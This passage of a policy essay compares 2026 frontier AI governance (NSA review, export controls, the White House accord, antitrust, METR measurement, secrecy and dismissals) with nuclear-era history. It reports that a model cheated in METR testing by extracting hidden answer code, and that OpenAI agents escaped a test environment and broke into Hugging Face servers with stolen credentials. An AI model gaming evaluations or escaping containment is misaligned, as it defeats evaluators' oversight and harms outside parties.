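The Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project veterans founded in 1945, published one of the more detailed critiques, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The paper objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges the models against it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It also notes that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. Non-government bodies run these centres with government money, much as the University of California ran Los Alamos.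 The centres take no money from AI developers, which should make them independent of the companies, but they would still depend on the Defense Department for contracts.

### Is it licensing?

The agencies finished the detailed framework on 1 August but did not publish it. The White House showed it to a selected group of technology companies that left out most smaller and open-source developers, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. More than 25 organisations from the left and the right wrote to ask for its release, arguing that the secrecy favours the largest companies. It was still secret in October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, notes that outsiders could not tell which models it covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

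"De facto licensing" is only a partly accurate description of the framework. The 1954 act made it a crime to run a reactor without a licence, whereas a company that releases a model without showing it to the NSA breaks no rule in the June order. But the AI companies also have less protection than the reactor owners had. The 1954 act had a chapter on applications, hearings and appeals to the courts, while the 2026 order expressly gives nobody any right to enforce against the government. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticises the order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking.

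The better evidence for licensing comes from a separate episode, described in Rasser (2026), *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Security researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. About a day later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The order had disclaimed any licensing requirement ten days earlier. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching the models off for everybody. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June.

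The government relied on export control law, but it is unclear whether that law applies, because the software never leaves the country when a foreigner types a question to a model on an American server. By Anthropic's account, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Rasser objects that the government had no trusted procedure for checking the concern and nothing milder to use than an emergency order, though he does not claim the concern was baseless. He wants Congress to set up an agency with a trusted procedure and milder options.

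For 18 days, an American official controlled the release of a private company's most advanced models by letter, without owning anything. A developer who remembers that June has good reason to treat the NSA's invitation as more than an invitation. The word "licensing," which critics apply to the framework, therefore better describes the government's conduct over the whole summer.

### The September accord

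On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that each company would set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check that they work, and create a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Some companies were already doing parts of this. The text adds that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

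Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing it. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump also talked about a committee of about ten people to oversee the whole enterprise, and said of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other".

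Everything in the accord happens inside the companies. An auditor reports to a board committee, and the board decides what to do. In that respect it is nearly the opposite of the 1946 act, under which government inspectors visited government-owned plants. The accord may still matter to the researchers who run a company's safety tests, since bad results now have a formal route to the directors, though the directors are free to ignore them.

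Congress has not filled the gap. Duball describes it as deadlocked, with Trump opposed to federal legislation and the House Speaker calling earlier proposals obsolete. Some people outside government want the state to go much further. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that protecting the companies' laboratories should become a national security responsibility rather than remain a private business decision.

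### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The year's longest conflict between a frontier AI company and the state was over how the military could use the company's models. Anthropic wanted to keep restricting the use of its models, chiefly for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that firms using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the department. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called Anthropic's Dario Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex".

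The government did not get its way quickly. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) report in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* that by 10 June the White House had been "slapped down" for trying to ban Anthropic's products, and federal agencies were eager to get the company's newest model. The export control letter arrived two days later. Rasser notes that some people would call the letter retaliation, though his own argument does not depend on that.

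It is hard to imagine DuPont doing the same. A contractor at Hanford could decline to renew its contract, but it could not set conditions on how the Air Force used the plutonium. Anthropic could set conditions on the use of its model because it owned the model and had plenty of other customers. The government could threaten the business of every defence contractor that used Anthropic, turn to rival AI companies and, if necessary, use export law. Because neither side could give the other orders, they bargained.

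Anthropic's staff had an employer that was willing and able to refuse the military, which no bomb designer ever had. But the company, not its staff, made that decision. Employees at rival firms wrote open letters in support, but Amodei decided what Anthropic would refuse and could have traded the refusal away. He signed the accord at the White House six months later.

### More people to persuade

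Atomic scientists came close to facing a single decision-maker, the President. Other bodies did have a role. Alongside the five commissioners, the 1946 act set up a committee of nine civilian scientific advisers and a military committee that could object to the commissioners' actions, and Congress controlled the money. But serious disagreements between the commission and the military went to the President, "whose decision shall be final". The commission also needed the President's consent each year to make bombs, so in principle anyone who persuaded the President could have stopped production.

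No single body controls AI. The directors of each company decide what it trains and releases. The NSA, the Commerce Department and the Pentagon can each constrain an American company in a different way. State legislatures have been passing AI laws while Congress debates. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). Chinese companies answer to the Chinese government.

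An AI researcher therefore has many more places to take a warning. If the chief executive will not listen, a regulator in Brussels might, and no single official can block every route as a handful of officials did in 1945. Unusual routes can work quickly. In the June episode, a technical finding at Amazon reached the cabinet and led to the shutdown of two models in about a day. However, each decision covers less, because a researcher who persuades one company or government, such as Anthropic or Washington, still has to persuade others, such as OpenAI or Beijing.

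### Agreeing to slow down

American antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree among themselves to hold back better products. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and such an agreement could look like one.

The weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore competed hard over bomb designs, but both stopped testing when President Eisenhower suspended nuclear tests at the end of October 1958. They didn't need to reach an agreement with each other because the federal government owned them both. When Congress let private firms into nuclear power, it made them subject to antitrust law. The 1954 act specified that it exempted no one from the Sherman Act, and it gave the Attorney General up to 90 days to advise whether a proposed commercial licence would harm competition.

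On 18 September 2026 a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI business that Elon Musk merged into SpaceX. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown. The Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that the companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

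The suit looks weak if it rests only on public statements. The relevant part of the Sherman Act applies to agreements, so a company that slows down on its own does not violate it, and American courts have long protected competitors who jointly ask the government for regulation. Private talks about who will pause which training run, and for how long, would be much riskier legally. The September accord probably avoids the most serious risk because it covers audits and controls and does not limit training, though a President's approval does not by itself exempt an agreement from antitrust law. Still, it was awkward for Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to say eleven days after the suit was filed that developers were "moving together as one", even though Nvidia is not a defendant.

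A formal antitrust exemption would remove the doubt. However, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* in November opposed one, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Their opposition is reasonable, since an exemption broad enough to cover a pause might also cover an agreement to keep prices high or shut out smaller rivals.

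Researchers who want a slowdown have two safer options. They can press their own company to slow down alone, which is lawful but loses the company business to competitors. Or they can ask the government to slow every company at once, but then they need the state almost as much as the atomic scientists did, and no single government official can order this.

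## How fast the technology changes

Getting a government to slow the AI companies takes time, and the models keep improving while officials deliberate. Many writers who compare AI with nuclear technology say that AI moves faster. They can mean that its capabilities grow faster, that experts' knowledge of it goes out of date faster, or that institutions respond too slowly to keep up. These speeds can differ a lot. For example, an expert can leave the laboratory for ten years and still give good advice about a technology if each new version works on the same principles as the last.

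### The nuclear timetable

| Date | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discover fission in Berlin | |
| August 1945 | The United States drops two atomic bombs on Japan | 6 years 8 months |
| August 1946 | President Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act | 1 year |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb | 3 years |
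| November 1952 | The United States tests the first thermonuclear device, which uses a fission bomb to set off fusion | 3 years 2 months |
| August 1963 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign a treaty banning all nuclear tests except underground ones | 10 years 9 months |

AI may not be moving faster than nuclear weapons did in the 1940s. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, roughly two thousand times that of the largest conventional bomb of the war. The hydrogen device tested in 1952 was nearly 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. That averages out to a doubling about every nine months over seven years, though the increase came in one jump. Knowledge also went out of date quickly. A physicist who left nuclear research at the end of 1940 and came back two years later would have missed the discovery of plutonium and the first controlled chain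 reaction.

Weapons development slowed after that. The United States tested its largest bomb in March 1954 and never tried to exceed its yield. Designers then made warheads lighter and missiles more accurate, which greatly changed military strategy, but this took decades. The W76 warhead, which the US Navy began to deploy in 1978, is still in service after a refurbishment. Richard Garwin, who worked out the design of the 1952 device at the age of 23, was still advising the government on nuclear weapons half a century later.

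Congress passed the first American law on atomic energy within a year of Hiroshima, after a campaign by scientists. The law was easier to write than that short time suggests, because the bomb hardly changed during that year. The two bombs that the military tested at Bikini Atoll in July 1946 had the same basic design as the Nagasaki bomb. The test ban took much longer, but advisers had time to master one of the main technical disputes, whether outsiders could tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, because it stayed much the same for years.

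### What METR measures

The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. It defines an AI agent's time horizon as the length of task the agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50 percent. An agent is a model that can act by itself, for example by writing and running code.

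METR gives the agent a large set of mostly software tasks and works out how long each one takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *h* is the time horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. A horizon of 27 hours therefore does not mean that the model works for 27 hours. It may finish in minutes, and it fails half the time on tasks of that length.

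In November 2026 METR reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. These figures imply a slightly slower doubling, about every four months, but they come from different sets of tasks.

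The rate applies to work that software can check automatically, which makes it easy to train models by trial and error. Epoch AI also found that progress had sped up, but its *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that the evidence comes mostly from programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked this way. Models did worse on the tasks in METR's update that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar result from Epoch AI, which tried six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees on any task.

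Naam (2026) challenges METR's chart more directly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside the companies. At 80 percent reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those OpenAI saw in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If the 33-fold gap were constant, real work would be only about 18 months behind the benchmark, because that is how long 33-fold growth takes at METR's rate. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would mean that AI's usefulness in real work is growing more slowly than METR's figure, perhaps much more slowly.

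### Why measurement is getting harder

METR's tests must include tasks that the best models fail, and METR is running out of them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The test set had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those would take a person.

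METR has since added longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

Models also cheat on tests. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such cases, so the uncertainty came from the scoring rules as well as a shortage of tasks.

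The human times add more error. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed attempts by people and for tasks that few people had tried. A systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all models equally shifts the curve up or down without changing its slope. The slope could still be wrong if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

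Even an accurate time horizon is hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

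These problems matter in practice when companies or governments try to agree on a limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures in reply, but warned that limits based on loss have drawbacks. Pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could presumably stay within such a limit and still make its models much more capable.

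### Falling costs

AI also gets cheaper at any given level of ability. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell far faster than that average, dropping 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

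The rate varies widely from test to test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier Epoch AI range of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year for the fall in the price of running models. It also cites another study, in which the cost of a correct answer fell about 24-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only about 3-fold on another. Although the figure of 13 roughly describes AI in general, it is therefore a poor guide to any particular use.

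Falling costs let more people use an AI capability, whereas plutonium never became cheap enough for nuclear bombs to spread this way. Open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. An adviser who correctly tells a minister that only a handful of companies can do something may therefore be wrong a year later.

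### Two years in government

Suppose a researcher leaves a frontier AI company in January 2027 for a two-year government post. If the time horizon METR measures keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about 100-fold while the researcher is away. The length of task that public models complete half the time, now 27 hours, would rise to about 2,700 hours, which is well over a year of full-time work.

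The result is sensitive to the doubling time. A 10 percent error in the doubling time, in either direction, could put the factor anywhere from about 67 to 170. If progress returned to its pace from 2019 to 2025, when the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year, the factor would be about 11, which is still a large change in what the researcher is supposed to be an expert on.

The factor of 100 describes the models. It does not mean that the researcher has lost 99 percent of their expertise or that AI has become 100 times as useful. Usefulness can change by a very different amount. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, which came out a few months later. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour result in about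 4.4 hours. That 1.8 times speed-up is impressive for a few months, but the pilot covered only one task.

Officials probably most want to know what the best models can do, what they cost and which safeguards work, and this knowledge goes out of date first. In January 2026, for example, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. Seven weeks later, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra called the software forecasts much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original guess, but it comes from harder tasks, so it is hard to tell whether the forecast or the correction was better. An official who left the field a year ago will have even more trouble keeping track than Cotra, who works at METR.

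Former employees can only partly keep up by reading published research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Employees lose access to such evidence when they leave, and fast progress soon makes what they remember less useful.

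Other knowledge should last longer. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei co-wrote before Anthropic existed, described "reward hacking", in which an AI system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Ten years later, GPT-5.6 Sol did much the same thing when it extracted the hidden answer. Anyone who had studied the problem in 2016 would have known to look for it, even if they had never used a modern language model.

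The same is true of methods. The tasks METR was using in early 2026 were nearly useless for measuring the best models by March, but someone who had learned from them how to time human experts, hide the answers and detect cheating could apply all of it to the next set. A former employee also knows how a company decides to release a model and who inside it can hold a release back. A reorganisation could make some of this knowledge obsolete, but a better model would not. Nobody has tracked human expertise over time as METR has tracked models, so any estimate of how long each kind lasts is a guess.

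### Six weeks at Anthropic

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei notes that AI models went in four years from hardly being able to program to producing most of the leading AI companies' software. Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Over the same four years, Congress passed no general law on frontier AI. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models in August 2026.

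Other parts of government have moved quickly. The White House finished a testing framework two months after the June 2026 executive order, and the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its export control letter in about a day. Governments can evidently keep pace with AI through executive action, but they struggle to pass laws that fast. The bomb changed little during the year Congress spent on the 1946 act, whereas at METR's rate the time horizon grows tenfold in a year.

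A company can slow its own development without a law requiring it. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. No incident had prompted the decision, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

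The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimated a much smaller effect. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the project's model estimate that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so the company loses little progress toward those capabilities. The project is not neutral, since it wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). But its reasoning does not depend on that goal, and it praises another of Anthropic's measures.

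That measure is a 14-day wait before the company uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up while AI increasingly took over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model as Lifland and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A 14-day wait can matter more than a single six-week wait because it recurs with every new model. The effect is still limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates depend on one model of how AI speeds up its own development, so neither independently confirms the other.

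Amodei and Lifland may both be right, because they are measuring different things. A six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead over a rival but make little difference to when somebody builds a dangerous system. It may also give the company enough time to improve its security. Six weeks is much too short for Congress to write a law, which may be one reason the more than 1,000 employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter that summer addressed the government as well as their employers.

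### Who can stay up to date

The atomic scientists' long advisory careers suggest that a scientist can leave the laboratory and stay useful to the government for decades. What they had learned remained true because, from the mid-1950s, weapons changed slowly compared with the length of a career. AI changes too fast for the lesson to apply to knowledge of current models, but the lesson probably holds for advice on how to test a system, what tends to go wrong and when to distrust a company's results.

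At METR's rate the time horizon grows about threefold in six months, tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two, so shorter secondments bring in fresher knowledge. But a newcomer on a six-month term who needs several months to learn how an agency works would leave just as they became useful. Overlapping terms of about a year seem a reasonable compromise, provided that the agency has permanent staff who know what to ask the new arrivals.

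Permanent technical staff can stay current by working regularly with new models. A government team that has tested every major release for five years may know more about them than someone who left OpenAI two years ago. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission could get this knowledge from the laboratories it owned. The American government has no laboratory that trains frontier models, so its staff depend on what companies show them. The June order's early access helps, but it is voluntary and lasts at most 30 days, about a quarter of one doubling time. Amodei wants the law to require companies to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and he says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has begun working with some.

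A government that cannot match the salaries at frontier AI companies can still pay for good measurements of what models can do. Timing people on 50 long tasks would cost a million dollars or more, which is less than many senior researchers at those companies earn in a year. The government can also ask former company researchers to help design the measurements. Those researchers should tell officials when they last worked directly with the newest models, because even an accurate memory of what the models could not do may be seriously misleading after a year or two.

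## Clearances, secrecy and the power to silence

A researcher who leaves a frontier AI company for a government post may know what officials need to hear but be barred by contract from telling them. Atomic scientists, by contrast, could tell cleared officials nearly everything but could go to prison for telling a newspaper. In both cases someone else decides what the scientist may say, and what happens to a critic depends heavily on who that is and what they can take away.

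### Six kinds of restriction

The government classifies information it decides to keep secret. A personnel clearance allows a named person to see such information, and the government can withdraw the clearance. Even a cleared person may read a classified document only if their work requires it. Presidents have set most of these rules by executive order. Classification normally covers only information that the government owns, controls or paid for, so a company's discovery is not classified just because it is dangerous.

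Restricted Data is the main exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 defined it as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using that material for power, except what the Atomic Energy Commission chose to release. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it. On the government's reading, a physicist who works out a bomb design at home from library books may not publish it. The 1946 act allowed the death penalty for people who passed on Restricted Data intending to injure the United States.

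The government has rarely used this power against private citizens. In 1950 the commission made *Scientific American* destroy 3,000 copies of an issue because of a hydrogen bomb article by Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article on the same subject by a writer who had no clearance and worked from public sources and interviews. Other publications then printed similar material, and the government dropped the case. No higher court has decided whether Congress can make a private person's own ideas secret.

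In *The legacy of nuclear secrecy in the United States*, Wellerstein writes that physicists started a new era of secrecy after the discovery of fission, then both shaped and criticised the rules. In 1940, before any law required it, American physicists and journals agreed to withhold papers on fission. By 1946, Congress had made disclosure a crime.

AI companies rely mostly on private law. A trade secret is valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to protect, such as a training method or a model's weights. The company can sue anyone who takes it, and the Justice Department can prosecute. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets to benefit China. A confidentiality agreement is a contract that can cover much more than trade secrets, including arguments inside the company. Some contracts add a non-disparagement clause, a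 promise not to criticise the company even on the basis of public facts.

Export controls restrict what may leave the country, but showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California also counts as exporting it to that colleague's country. The controls can therefore work like a clearance rule based only on nationality, as they did for Anthropic's foreign employees in June 2026.

| Restriction | Who imposes it | What breaking it can cost | Is there an appeal? |
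|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel clearance | A government agency | The clearance, and usually any job that needs it | Yes, inside the government; courts rarely consider the merits |
| Classification | Officials acting for the President | Clearance, job and usually up to 10 years in prison | Cleared people can challenge a classification, and a panel from several agencies can overrule it |
| Restricted Data | Congress, by statute | Up to 10 years in prison, or life if the person meant to harm the country or help a foreign one | A request to the Energy Department to declassify, or a defence in court |
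| Trade secrecy | The company, through the courts | Damages, and up to 10 years in prison for theft, or 15 if it benefits a foreign government | Yes, in the ordinary courts |
| Confidentiality agreement | The company, by contract | Dismissal, damages and sometimes shares | Yes, in court or private arbitration |
| Export controls | Mainly the Commerce Department | Up to 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation | Mostly inside the department |

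In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a security clearance, and judges have since mostly refused to review whether an agency was right to withhold one. By contrast, a judge or arbitrator hears the case when a company sues an AI researcher, but usually not when it only fires one, because most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason.

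### The Oppenheimer case

J. Robert Oppenheimer is the best-known scientist to have lost a clearance. After the war he chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's committee of scientific advisers, which in October 1949 recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman went ahead anyway. By 1953 Oppenheimer was only an occasional consultant, on a contract due to expire on 30 June 1954.

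In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and secret information. On 21 December Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Oppenheimer that the commission was suspending his clearance, and raised the possibility of his resigning. Oppenheimer refused, because resigning would mean agreeing that he was unfit to serve.

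The formal letter of charges, dated 23 December, contained 24 allegations. Nearly all concerned Oppenheimer's ties to Communist friends, relatives and causes, mostly from before or during the war. They included a lie he had told security officers in 1943 to protect a friend, Haakon Chevalier, who had raised the possibility of passing information to the Soviet Union. The commission already knew most of this when it cleared him in 1947. The last allegation was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and discouraged others from working on it.

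A board of three heard Oppenheimer's case from 12 April to 6 May 1954. Gordon Gray was a university president, Thomas Morgan a retired businessman and Ward Evans a chemistry professor. The commission called the hearing an inquiry, not a trial, but its lawyer, Roger Robb, behaved like a prosecutor. Robb had a clearance and could surprise witnesses with secret files. Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, had none and had to leave the room when secret matters came up. The FBI was also listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. Most of the scientists who testified supported him. Edward Teller, the leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb, called Oppenheimer loyal but said he would feel more secure if public matters were in other hands.

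The board agreed unanimously that Oppenheimer was loyal but voted 2–1 against restoring his clearance. The majority cited his disregard for security rules, a lack of candour and his "disturbing" conduct over the hydrogen bomb. On 29 June, the day before his contract ran out, the commissioners also voted 4–1 against restoring his clearance. Their majority opinion no longer cited his conduct over the hydrogen bomb and relied instead on his associations and on "fundamental defects" in his character. The dissenters were Evans on the board and the physicist Henry Smyth on the commission, each the only scientist in his group.

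Officially, then, Oppenheimer's advice was not the reason he lost his clearance. Many historians doubt this. The friendships were more than ten years old and his contract had only months to run, so it is hard to see why officials would have gone to so much trouble if he had supported the hydrogen bomb.

The decision ended Oppenheimer's consulting work and his access to nuclear secrets. He did not go to prison or pay a fine, and he kept his main job as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton until 1966, even though Strauss was one of its trustees. He could still publish, lecture and criticise nuclear policy as long as he revealed nothing classified, but he seldom took a public position on that policy. In 1963 the commission gave him its highest award but did not restore his clearance.

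The loss was still severe for an adviser. Without a clearance, Oppenheimer could not see the evidence behind official claims, so he could not say with authority that they were wrong. He also could not get that evidence elsewhere, because only the federal government held it.

On 16 December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the 1954 decision on his security clearance, on the ground that the Atomic Energy Commission had broken its own rules. She did not decide whether he should have had a clearance.

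### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, two days after the White House accord, OpenAI said it had "parted ways" with three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, in part through work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). OpenAI also alleged a pattern of misconduct, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reports.

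Korbak said the outside organisation was METR. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, with Korbak as the technical contact. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was his communication with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

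Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a fuller account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They write that Korbak tried to follow the company's policies during an unprecedented investigation, while OpenAI was still working out what those policies were. Balesni was trying to get several companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot monitor. He removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, checked in with his managers and believed that senior people supported the work. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking to The Information, a news site that had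 reported on supposed new OpenAI models that would be harder to monitor.

OpenAI replied the next day that the fired researchers had broken "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company denied that it fired them over safety concerns or for speaking out. Balesni believes it fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

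The timing makes retaliation plausible. All three had been posting about AI risk for weeks, and on 11 September Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. But 394 OpenAI employees had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, so the company had many others to choose from if it wanted to punish public criticism. The dispute seems to be at least partly about how much safety staff may tell outsiders without asking first. A neutral party could probably determine whether the policies were clear by comparing them with the messages, but no neutral party has published a finding.

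| | Oppenheimer, 1954 | Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The Atomic Energy Commission | OpenAI |
| Official grounds | Character and associations | Mishandling sensitive information |
| Procedure | Written charges, a hearing of nearly four weeks and written opinions | An internal investigation |
| What they lost | Access to all nuclear secrets, and government advisory work | Their jobs, access to OpenAI's models and presumably any unvested shares |
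| Where they could still work | Anywhere that did not need a clearance | Rival companies, nonprofits, universities or government |
| What they could still say | Anything not classified | Anything not confidential to OpenAI |

Oppenheimer's procedure was unfair, but it was much better than the one the OpenAI researchers got. The commission published the transcript, so historians have been able to check its reasons. The researchers lost much less than he did, because no company controls access to the whole field. The phrase "breach of trust" may still hurt their job prospects, since a rival worried about leaks could hesitate to hire someone OpenAI has accused of mishandling secrets.

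Korbak and colleagues say the firings have frightened former colleagues who used to raise concerns freely. They ask OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep its promise to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Writing down the rules for staff would take OpenAI little effort, especially if the rules really were clear, and would help whichever side is right.

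### What OpenAI used to make people sign

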